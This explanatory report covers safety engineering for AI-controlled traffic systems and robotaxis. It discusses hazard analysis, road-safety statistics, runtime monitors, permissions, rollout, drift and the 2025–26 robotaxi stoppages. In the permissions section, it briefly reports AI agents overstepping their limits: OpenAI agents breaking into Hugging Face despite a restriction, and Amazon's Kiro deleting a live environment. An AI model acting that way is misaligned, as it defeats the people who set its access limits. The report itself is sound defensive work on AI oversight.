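In the fourth step, they work out how the controller could break the second constraint. Rain in the camera might make the road look empty. The controller might have the right count but give the main road priority. It might request a green light that the coordinator then cancels, or send the command to a lamp that has failed. Each scenario needs its own remedy. The controller must treat a dark picture as a sign that somebody is waiting, the two-minute limit must override the objective, the coordinator must be unable to reset that timer, and a failed lamp must raise an alarm. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for writing such scenarios, partly to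 help beginners who get stuck and to help reviewers spot gaps.

The method can find dangers that arise even when no part breaks. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during descent. The computer received a false touchdown signal and shut off the thrusters in mid-air. This is probably how NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Testing the computer on its own with correct signals would have found nothing wrong.

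STPA doesn't estimate how often anything will happen, and a large system can produce hundreds of unsafe control actions. A guide from VTT, Finland's technical research centre, therefore adds a way to rank the results. The analysis also depends on who takes part. Asking what happens if a program writes its data too late would have pointed towards the cause of the 2025 AWS outage, but that question is much easier to think of after the outage.

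### How far a fleet would have to drive

Tests cover the situations that testers think of or happen to encounter, so they can miss the most dangerous ones, which are rare. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they killed fewer people than human drivers do. Traffic crashes killed 32,719 people in the US in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

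Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers. For a clean record to count as evidence against this at 95 per cent confidence, such cars must have only a 5 per cent chance of achieving it:

e^(−pn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05)/p = 2.996/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

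A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Cars with half the human death rate could easily fail this test, because they would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Showing a modest improvement takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists three estimates of the distance needed: 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement (RAND), 5 billion for 50 per cent (Volvo) and 30 billion for 99.9 per cent (Mobileye). According to the paper, all three rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The paper proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

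The objection matters most for Mobileye's figure, because at RAND's death rate, cars that were 99.9 per cent safer would cause about a third of a death in 30 billion miles. RAND's improved cars would cause about 44 deaths in 5 billion miles, which is enough for the normal distribution to work reasonably well.

The formula also applies to other infrastructure. To show that NATS's flight-plan software fails less than once in 15 million plans, engineers would have to run 45 million plans through it without a failure. It had handled 15 million in about five years, so at that rate the test would take about fifteen years. Strictly, they would have to start again after every change to the software, unless they could show that the change did not matter.

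Simulation can test a system on millions of cases overnight, but only on situations the simulator can represent. If the simulator's builders never thought of duplicate waypoint names, it would not produce the flight plan that stopped NATS.

### What the road record shows so far

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the longest driverless record of any US fleet. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Alphabet's chief executive said in October that Waymo had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla has claimed 10 million, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether this includes supervised driving.

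The 300 million miles exceed RAND's 275 million, but that threshold applies only to a record without deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate also includes crashes that the surviving driver did not cause. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

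The right benchmark also depends on the city. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a republished company blog post, reports that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. Multiplying RAND's figure by those ratios gives about 825 million miles for Boston and 92 million for Memphis. Waymo accepts that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison.

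Crashes that cause injuries are common enough to compare between Waymo and human drivers. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, the newest peer-reviewed study, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares 127 million Waymo miles up to September 2025 with human driving in the same places at the same hours. It matches the hours because the fleet operates late at night, when people crash most.

| Outcome | Difference from human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
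|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| Airbag deployment | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

The adjustment for time and place raises the human crash rate by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly 69 to 75 per cent.

Waymo's own researchers produced this study, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, released such a check in July 2026 and has submitted it to a journal. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They did this because robotaxi companies had to report even the most minor crashes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Over about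 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 68 per cent lower than the human rate.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions in crashes that vary by city, from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, and a 4 per cent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two figures for that city count different crashes, and Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the parts of the city where it drives most. Across all the cities, IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's overall figure.

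Automated cars appear safer partly because many are empty when they crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that nobody was aboard in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. Jang attributed to this about 42 per cent of the gap between automated and human driving in the share of crashes that injured someone. An empty car means fewer injuries, but it is no evidence of better driving. Counting tow-aways would make automated cars look worse than they are, because companies tow a car that cannot resume driving itself even if the damage is slight. In the federal data, 791 crashes ended with only the automated car being towed, and 159 with a tow for the other party.

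Insurance claims are less affected by differences in police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for the overall driving population.

Several kinds of data support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets. A good record applies only to the operational design domain in which the fleet achieved it, and these comparisons exclude freeways, where regulators found a different kind of problem. In November 2026, California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service over "recurring incursions" into restricted areas. According to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, one car had driven into a construction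 zone and another had tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding traffic back.

### Making the argument explicit

A developer has to decide whether a system is ready before there is any record of how it performs in use. Waymo, for example, bases this decision on a safety case and uses its road data to check the decision afterward. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

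UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics it must address, but doesn't set a pass mark for road tests. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. AMLAS, a method the University of York published in 2021, applies to a single learned component. Its six stages are defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, checking it and installing it.

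One small piece of a safety case for the invented junction might look like this:

- **Claim:** in the conditions the city has specified, the camera model overlooks no more than one waiting cyclist in 1,000.
- **Argument:** this will hold if the test recordings represent the junction, the developers did not train the model on them, and the installed camera produces pictures like those in the test.
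- **Evidence:** the model found every cyclist in 3,000 test recordings. Records show that the training pictures came from other days, and an engineer has compared the installed camera with the test camera.

RAND's formula gives 2.996/0.001, or 2,996 recordings, which rounds to 3,000. Writing the argument out helps a reviewer find its weaknesses. If all 3,000 recordings come from the same 150 commuters, the cases are not independent and the true sample is much smaller. If only 40 recordings show a cyclist on a wet night, the camera could detect the cyclist in all 40 and still have a miss rate of up to 7 per cent in those conditions. The city could collect more recordings, or keep the weaker claim and rely on the two-minute limit when the camera misses someone.

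Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. The developer who writes the case also wants to sell the system. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the writers of its safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

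Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who know the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases". Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. Others keep the safety case but add "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the cyclist claim, one defeater would be that most of the recordings are from summer. The argument is not finished until someone has answered each defeater or accepted the remaining risk in writing. Another remedy is to pay an independent reviewer who doesn't lose money if the launch is late.

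These remedies are plausible, but there is little experimental evidence on how well they work. The people who wrote the claims may write defeaters that they can easily answer. It helps to have a different team write the defeaters and to count how many lead to a design change. If none do after months of work, the team probably did not try hard enough to find problems.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

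Engineers can stop a complex controller's dangerous commands from taking effect without having to prove that it will never give one. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor replaces any command that would leave a safe range. US traffic signals have had a basic version for decades. If a conflict monitor in the roadside cabinet detects green lights for two conflicting directions at once, it switches the junction to flashing red.

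Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more general design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It pairs the complex controller with a simple one that performs worse but that engineers can fully verify. The safe range consists of every state from which the simple controller could still keep the system out of danger. At each check, the monitor calculates the worst state the complex controller could put the system in before the next check. If that state is outside the safe range, the simple controller takes over.

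Suppose an AI agent controls the signal at the end of a motorway exit with room for 40 cars. A longer queue would reach back into fast traffic. Cars arrive at 12 a minute. The simple controller is a fixed timetable that may need a minute to turn the exit's signal green, and then clears 20 cars a minute. The queue can grow by 12 cars after the timetable takes over, so the safe range ends at 28. The monitor checks the queue every 30 seconds, and 6 more cars can arrive between checks, so it must hand control to the timetable as soon as it counts more than 22.

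Choosing the arrival rate is the hard part. If the engineers allow for 18 cars a minute, the limit falls to 13 cars, and the timetable may take over on ordinary evenings when the agent is doing well. When a football match ends and 30 cars arrive each minute, even an empty exit could overflow before the timetable gives it a green. No limit works in that case, so the city would need a bigger exit, a faster simple controller or police on the road. A monitor with no bugs can still fail to prevent an overflow if the engineers assume 12 cars a minute and 30 arrive.

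For a whole district, engineers usually can't calculate the safe range exactly, because there are too many possible combinations of queues. They use a smaller range that they can prove safe, which gives the AI less freedom. Some public services have no physical quantity to measure. A monitor for benefit decisions could block any debt above a fixed amount until a person has checked it, but it couldn't determine whether the debt was correct.

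Control also has to return to the agent eventually. If the agent regains control when the queue drops to 22 cars and loses it again at 23, the signal may switch back and forth, as AWS's health checks did with working servers. The city could require the queue to stay below ten for five minutes before the agent resumes.

### Why backups disappoint

The monitor on the motorway exit fails if it uses the same wet camera as the agent to count cars. Designers often calculate the benefit of a second channel as if the two failed independently. On that assumption, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would both fail once in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

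Suppose instead that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. Shared failures then occur in 0.05 × 0.001 of demands, or 50 in a million. The remaining failures coincide by chance in 0.00095² of demands, which adds about 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, or about 51 times the rate the designer expected.

| Arrangement | Failures per million demands |
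|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 |
| Two channels, fully independent | 1 |
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | 11 |
| Two channels, 5% of failures shared | 51 |
| Three channels, the same 5% shared by all | 50 |
| Two copies that always fail on the same input | 1,000 |

Adding a third channel barely reduces failures, while cutting the shared part from 5 to 1 per cent removes four-fifths of them. The last row resembles NATS's backup, which ran the same program as the primary system. Such a backup still protects against a broken disk.

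A second program written by different people helps less than one might hope, because it can still fail on the same inputs as the first. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Over a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Two AI models trained on similar pictures could well make the same mistakes too.

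Greater differences between the two channels give more protection. A wire loop under the road detects a car magnetically, so rain on a lens doesn't affect it. Separate power supplies and different update days also reduce the percentage of failures that disable both channels. Each difference adds cost and equipment to maintain, and the true percentage is hard to measure because such failures are rare. Engineers should therefore calculate the result for several percentages and be suspicious of any design that is acceptable only at zero.

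### What an AI agent may touch

In December 2025, the US agencies CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* jointly with cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It gives advice on using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and signals.

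CISA and its partner agencies give four principles for using AI in operational technology: understand AI and its risks, decide whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and continuous testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. They say large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. They list model drift over time and bypassed safety processes among the significant risks. The advice covers both purchased systems and those built in-house, but operators have to set numerical limits, such as an acceptable miss rate, themselves.

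A long-standing security rule called least privilege limits the damage an agent can do by giving each user or program only the access its task requires. The agent in the invented city could enter a false road closure only because it had permission to edit the records. Under least privilege, it could read road closures but not enter or change them. It could propose green times between, say, 7 and 90 seconds, only for its own junctions, and its access would expire at the end of each shift.

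A separate program has to enforce these limits, because the agent may misread or ignore an instruction in its prompt. OpenAI's agents discussed the restriction on their method at length before they broke into Hugging Face. If the city's database rejects every closure from the agent's account, the limit holds regardless of how the agent reasons about closures.

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If an agent both reads complaints from the public and changes signal timings, anyone who writes a complaint might be able to influence the lights. The city could split the work between two agents and let them exchange only a short, fixed form, with fields for the junction and the type of problem. Limiting how quickly an agent can make changes also helps. The agent in Beijing's Haidian district can write 200 timing plans in 50 seconds, but a person who spends half a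 minute on each would need an hour and forty minutes to check them. An operator could let the agent change five junctions an hour without approval and require a person to approve any more.

Tight permissions can delay urgent work. When a burst water main floods a road, an agent that isn't allowed to record the closure has to wait for someone who is. Staff who often face such delays will tend to widen the agent's access and forget to narrow it again. At Amazon, a role with more access than intended let the coding agent Kiro delete a live environment. Permissions that expire automatically are a reasonable compromise, provided someone is on duty to grant them.

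### Releasing changes in stages

Operators should install a new version in a few places first and keep the old one ready to restore. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers around the world at once and crashed about 8.5 million of them, including some at airlines and hospitals. This was ordinary software rather than an autonomous system. A trial on a few thousand computers would have exposed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

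Staged release is much better at catching frequent failures than rare ones. If a new version causes one dangerous event in every 1,000 junction-days, a week's trial at one junction has a 0.7 per cent chance of revealing it. Running the trial at all 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district would raise the chance to 35 per cent. By RAND's formula, all 62 would have to run for about 48 days without an event to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below one in 1,000. Starting small helps mainly by limiting how many people a bad version can harm before somebody notices.

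Operators also need to test rollback, the return to an earlier version, because the old program may be unable to read data that the new one has saved. If a new model enters a false road closure, restoring the old model leaves the closure in the records, so the operator also has to be able to undo the agent's actions. The rollback command should use a separate path, in case the update has cut off the normal one.

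### Watching for drift

A model can get worse without anyone changing it, because the world around it changes. A tree may grow across the camera's view, or electric scooters may become popular after the developers have collected their training pictures. Engineers call this drift. They can detect it by comparing the model's output with an independent measurement, such as readings from the wire loop under the road.

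Suppose a thousand cars a day use the side street, and the camera and the loop normally disagree about 2 per cent of them. They then disagree about 20 times a day on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. An alarm set three standard deviations above that average goes off at 34. If the disagreement rate rises to 3 per cent, the daily count averages only 30, and the alarm misses the change on about three days in four. Over ten days, the total is around 300 instead of 200, which is seven standard deviations above normal. Slow drift is therefore easier to see in totals over a week or more, while a daily alarm catches sudden breakdowns.

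The comparison does not show which device has changed, and it misses errors that both devices make. A bicycle with a carbon-fibre frame may contain too little metal for the loop to detect, so if the camera also fails to detect it, the two readings match and the error goes unnoticed. The city should occasionally have a person watch the junction and count the traffic.

A supplier that runs an agent as an online service may change the model without notice, so the operator can run a fixed set of test situations every week. If the results get worse, the operator can return the junctions to fixed timings while engineers find out why. A retrained model counts as a new version and has to go through the tests and the staged release again.

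## Designing fleets to fail safely and people to take over

An operator who loses confidence in an AI signal controller can return its junctions to fixed timings. A driverless car has no equivalent fallback, so it usually stops when its software can't work out what to do. One stopped car on a city street is normally a nuisance, because traffic goes round it until somebody fetches it. If a hundred cars stop for the same reason, they can block the roads that ambulances and recovery crews need.

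Suppose an ambulance has to drive through 20 of a district's 1,000 street blocks. A single car stopped at random has a 2 per cent chance of being on the route. With a hundred such cars, the chance that none is on the route is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, and the ambulance meets two on average. Five crews that each need half an hour per car would clear one car in half an hour, but a hundred would take them ten hours. Real stops tend to cluster at junctions on busy roads, which ambulances also use, so assuming that cars stop at random is probably optimistic.

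### What a car can do when it cannot continue

A car's fallback depends on how much of it still works:

- **Continue with reduced function.** With a dirty sensor, the car can slow down, avoid fast roads and return to its depot.
- **Leave the lane.** The car pulls into a parking space or onto the shoulder. This takes working sensors, steering and a map, but not necessarily contact with the operator.
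- **Stop in place.** The car brakes in its lane and turns on its hazard lights. This is right for a car that can no longer see or steer, and it is the worst outcome for everybody behind it.

An automated vehicle that cannot continue enters a state called the minimal risk condition. Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, the car can stop either at the roadside or in its current path. "Minimal" therefore means the lowest risk the car can achieve in the circumstances, which may still be high.

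*On Waymo's Traffic Jams* continues Smith's four-year push to add a minimum standard to this definition. A level 4 system is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Smith, who works on the law of automated driving, argues that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, may be only level 3, which relies on a person to take over. The standard can't be absolute, because a car with broken steering can't leave its lane. But a rule could allow a stop in the lane only when the car has lost the ability to do anything better.

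### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes the software first requests confirmation from remote operators, who answer a car's questions or direct it when it is stuck. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these operators send advice but do not take control of the car.

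Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. In this outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent confirmation requests so close together that a backlog formed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

In a later filing, Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that some signals were out by noon but its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended rides and began parking cars or calling them back.

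Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes these as more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, about two per car. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of the stops. Waymo says some stops had other causes than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion, but even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been about one for every four or five crossings.

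The remaining stops delayed emergency crews and tied up city dispatchers. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times that day, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

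SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency cautions that city staff keep these records to run emergency services, not to measure robotaxis, and that the effects of stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

The two accounts differ in places. Firefighters heading for the burning substation had to move a Waymo out of the way at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests, so the backlog cannot easily explain that stop. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand, while the city counts at least four. Waymo may simply not have been told about the others, since a fire crew in a hurry has little reason to inform the company.

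The backlog is reasonably well established as the main cause, though the evidence comes from Waymo's own logs and no outsider has published a check of them. Smith offered other explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The blackout might have cut communications, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have managed its queue badly, for instance by ignoring that some robotaxis were blocking others. The last explanation has some support. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo later told city supervisors it was creating a system to decide which problems to handle first.

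Under the five kinds of cause, this was an interaction failure, because no part had to malfunction. The self-driving cars followed their instruction to request confirmation and the human assistants answered as they normally did, but the cars were held up waiting for an assistant's attention.

### How the queue gets out of hand

Suppose 40 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they clear 80 requests a minute. If 120 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute, and after half an hour 1,200 requests are waiting. A new request then waits 1,200/80 = 15 minutes.

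A manager who watches waiting times will see almost nothing wrong until demand passes 80 requests a minute. At 72, the same 40 people are busy 90 per cent of the time, yet the average wait is only about three seconds by the standard queueing formula for random arrivals. It is better to watch for sudden rises in requests, as Waymo's new internal alert does for requests about dark signals.

A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. If demand falls to 60 a minute after that half hour, the queue shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another hour to clear. This may partly explain why most of San Francisco's reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

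The size of the fleet limits the queue, because a waiting car does not send a second request from the next junction. A queue of 1,200 therefore needs at least 1,200 cars, and with 800 cars the wait in this example could not exceed ten minutes. A car stopped in the middle of a junction for ten minutes can still block a bus, and once traffic has closed in around the car, a reply may no longer be enough to free it.

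### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

The cars in Wuhan probably had a different problem: they could not reach anybody. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across the city. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

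A traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026). A later article, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100. Apollo Go had about 400 cars in Wuhan, according to Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), so roughly a quarter of the local fleet stopped. An explanation of the cause should account for why the others did not. Either many of them were off the road at that hour or the failure reached only part of the fleet. The Sing Tao article also relays a Bloomberg report that China had stopped issuing new licences for automated cars.

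The police announced early the next morning that all passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt, but some passengers described being stranded in traffic. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* (2026) reports that a Mr Lu's car stopped on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides. His calls on the in-car phone kept getting cut off. At about 10 pm the car drove itself to the shoulder, and an hour later police and an Apollo Go driver arrived. A Ms Zhou, also stuck on an elevated road, got out only when a passing traffic officer helped her. TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me* relays another passenger's account of about 90 minutes in a stranded car.

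Other passengers got out more easily. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) quotes one who pressed the SOS button after ten minutes, spoke to an agent within seconds and walked off. The police statement doesn't contradict any of these accounts, because it covered injuries but not how long people waited or who rescued them. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that videos also showed cars that had run into the back of stopped robotaxis.

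Only part of the explanation is official. The police made a preliminary finding of "system failure", which is too broad to identify the cause. An automated message in Lu's car and Apollo Go's customer service both attributed the problem to the network. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, inferred from outside the company that the cars had more likely lost communication with its backend than suffered a driving software failure, and told Wang so. By July, 数智研究社 was presenting lost contact with the cloud as the root cause, followed by an automatic stop in place, but it named no official source.

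Lu's account somewhat supports Zhu's inference. His car eventually moved to the shoulder by itself, so its sensors, steering and driving software must have been working by then. If they had worked all along, the car could have left the lane at once, and the error was designing it to wait for the cloud. But the whole car may have recovered at about 10 pm. The car's log would show which happened.

Unnamed industry insiders quoted by HK01 thought a safety self-check had stopped the cars. They compared it with San Francisco, where they said a mandatory minimal-risk strategy had halted Waymo's cars. The comparison is doubtful, because Waymo said its cars were waiting for replies.

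On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish its findings. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed. The status of the service is also unclear. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported in August that people could book rides again in three districts. In November, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), local authorities told residents that Apollo Go was doing road tests in one of those districts to prepare for a phased return of commercial service. The August rides may have been part of a trial, or Baidu may have paused them again.

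### Comparing the remedies

The table applies the main remedies to the invented queue, where 120 requests arrive each minute and 40 assistants clear 80.

| Remedy | What stops the queue growing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | 60 assistants instead of 40 | The extra 20 must start within minutes and have little to do on most days |
| Fewer questions | Each car sends a third fewer requests | Some cars go ahead when they should have waited |
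| One answer for a whole area | A person confirms the blackout once for every car in it | One mistake reaches every car |
| Fewer cars | A third of them park | Riders lose the service, and parking takes time and space |
| Local decisions | Nothing, but waiting cars leave the road | The car needs working sensors and somewhere to go |

The simplest remedy is to hire more remote operators. NDTV's *Are Driverless Taxis Really The Future?* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. According to KQED, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles in March 2026, or one for every 43. If all 70 had been free and had spent 30 seconds on each request, they could have answered one request from each of the 829 cars in about six minutes.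 But they serve the whole country, and a car in a blackout may need help repeatedly because it meets one dark signal after another. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to tell supervisors its ratio of operators to cars, so it is uncertain how many of the 70 work at the same time.

One supervisor objected that some of the operators are in the Philippines. A Waymo manager replied that their location had made no difference. That is plausible, and staff on another continent are an advantage in a local blackout because their power stays on.

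Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and should let them cross with fewer confirmations. This addresses the cause of the queue, since hundreds of cars were sending requests about the same power cut. The risk depends on how often the confirmations were useful. If one in 2,000 prevents a crash, dropping 4,000 of them in an evening would allow two crashes. Neither of Waymo's accounts includes the number of times an assistant told a car to stay put, which is needed to judge the change.

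A limit on fleet size could depend on how many requests for help the company's assistants can handle. If each moving car sends a request every ten minutes during a blackout, 40 assistants can keep up with 800 cars. A company that wanted to run 1,200 would first have to hire more people or show that its cars need less help. But a cap may lead to more crashes on all the days when the traffic lights work, because Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets. Parking the excess cars only when an emergency begins would largely avoid this problem, provided there is room for them. At six metres each, 800 cars need nearly five kilometres of kerb.

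None of these measures would help a car that has lost its connection. If the communication theory about Wuhan is right, even a thousand remote assistants might have received no requests. Each car therefore has to be able to leave traffic using only its own equipment, as a draft Chinese standard would require when communication or remote assistance fails. For example, a car that gets no reply within a minute could leave the junction and wait at the kerb for as long as necessary. Letting cars decide locally is the only remedy that addresses both cities' failures, so it should come first, with staffing and fleet limits for the cases a car cannot handle.

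### Floods and hand signals

After the blackout, Waymo made changes aimed at future power outages. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded San Francisco's streets and several Waymos blocked junctions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). The company paused service at around 11 am. One car stood in a flooded crossing while other drivers went round it. The cause of the stops is unknown, including whether the cars were again waiting for replies.

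The company already knew that floods were a problem. In May it had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and another later did the same in Atlanta. An update that makes every car stop more readily at water can keep a passenger from getting stuck or worse, but it can also lead cars to block streets across a whole city, although nobody has shown that this happened in San Francisco.

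Two days after the flood, Waymo recalled its cars again, this time over closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Officers also directed traffic by hand during the 2025 blackout, so a fleet that can cross a junction where the signals are out still needs to follow the directions of an officer there.

### People as a fallback

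When software runs out of options, designers usually hand the problem to a person. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often works badly. Designers automate a job because they consider people slow and unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators have to watch a process that rarely goes wrong, then take over with rusty skills when it does. They get less practice as the automation improves, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

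Evidence that people are poor monitors is older than Bainbridge's paper. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. The best-known example on the road is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The employee in the driving seat, who was there to take over if necessary, was looking at a phone. US investigators blamed the employee's inattention and also Uber, for doing too little to guard against it.

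Skills don't all fade at the same rate. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the moving map and recognising a failed instrument. That is a bigger problem for takeover than rusty hand-flying, because someone who steps in during a failure has to understand the situation before touching any controls.

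Some evidence points to the same effect with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found a growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

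Remote staff also have to judge a street through cameras, which can be a problem. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk’s self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026) reports that in two of the 17 incidents Tesla had reported to the federal regulator, remote employees crashed the car themselves at low speed. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) describes a case from US accident investigators in which a remote operator told a Waymo to go past a school bus that had its warning lights flashing. It also reports that Waymo's connection has an average delay of about 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. A car going 25 miles an hour covers 2.8 metres in that time, which would matter a lot for remote driving but hardly at all for answering a question.

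An assistant's workload also changes abruptly. If eight requests a minute arrive on a quiet day, each of the 40 assistants in the example gets one every five minutes. In the blackout they get no break, and the questions are unfamiliar. If each answer then takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the team clears only 53 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 67 a minute instead of 40. A blackout staffing plan based on the normal answering time will therefore provide too few assistants.

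Even skilled and alert people may be too few to replace a machine. When NATS's flight-plan software stopped in 2023, its staff knew the manual procedure and used it successfully, but they could handle only about 8 per cent of the normal busy-hour volume.

### Making a takeover realistic

Drills would show how large these gaps are. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, as well as tabletop and on-street exercises with city agencies. A robotaxi company could test its assistants by sending them 120 recorded requests a minute, without warning, then measuring the wait times and counting the wrong answers. It could then cut the connection to fifty cars on a closed site and see where they stop.

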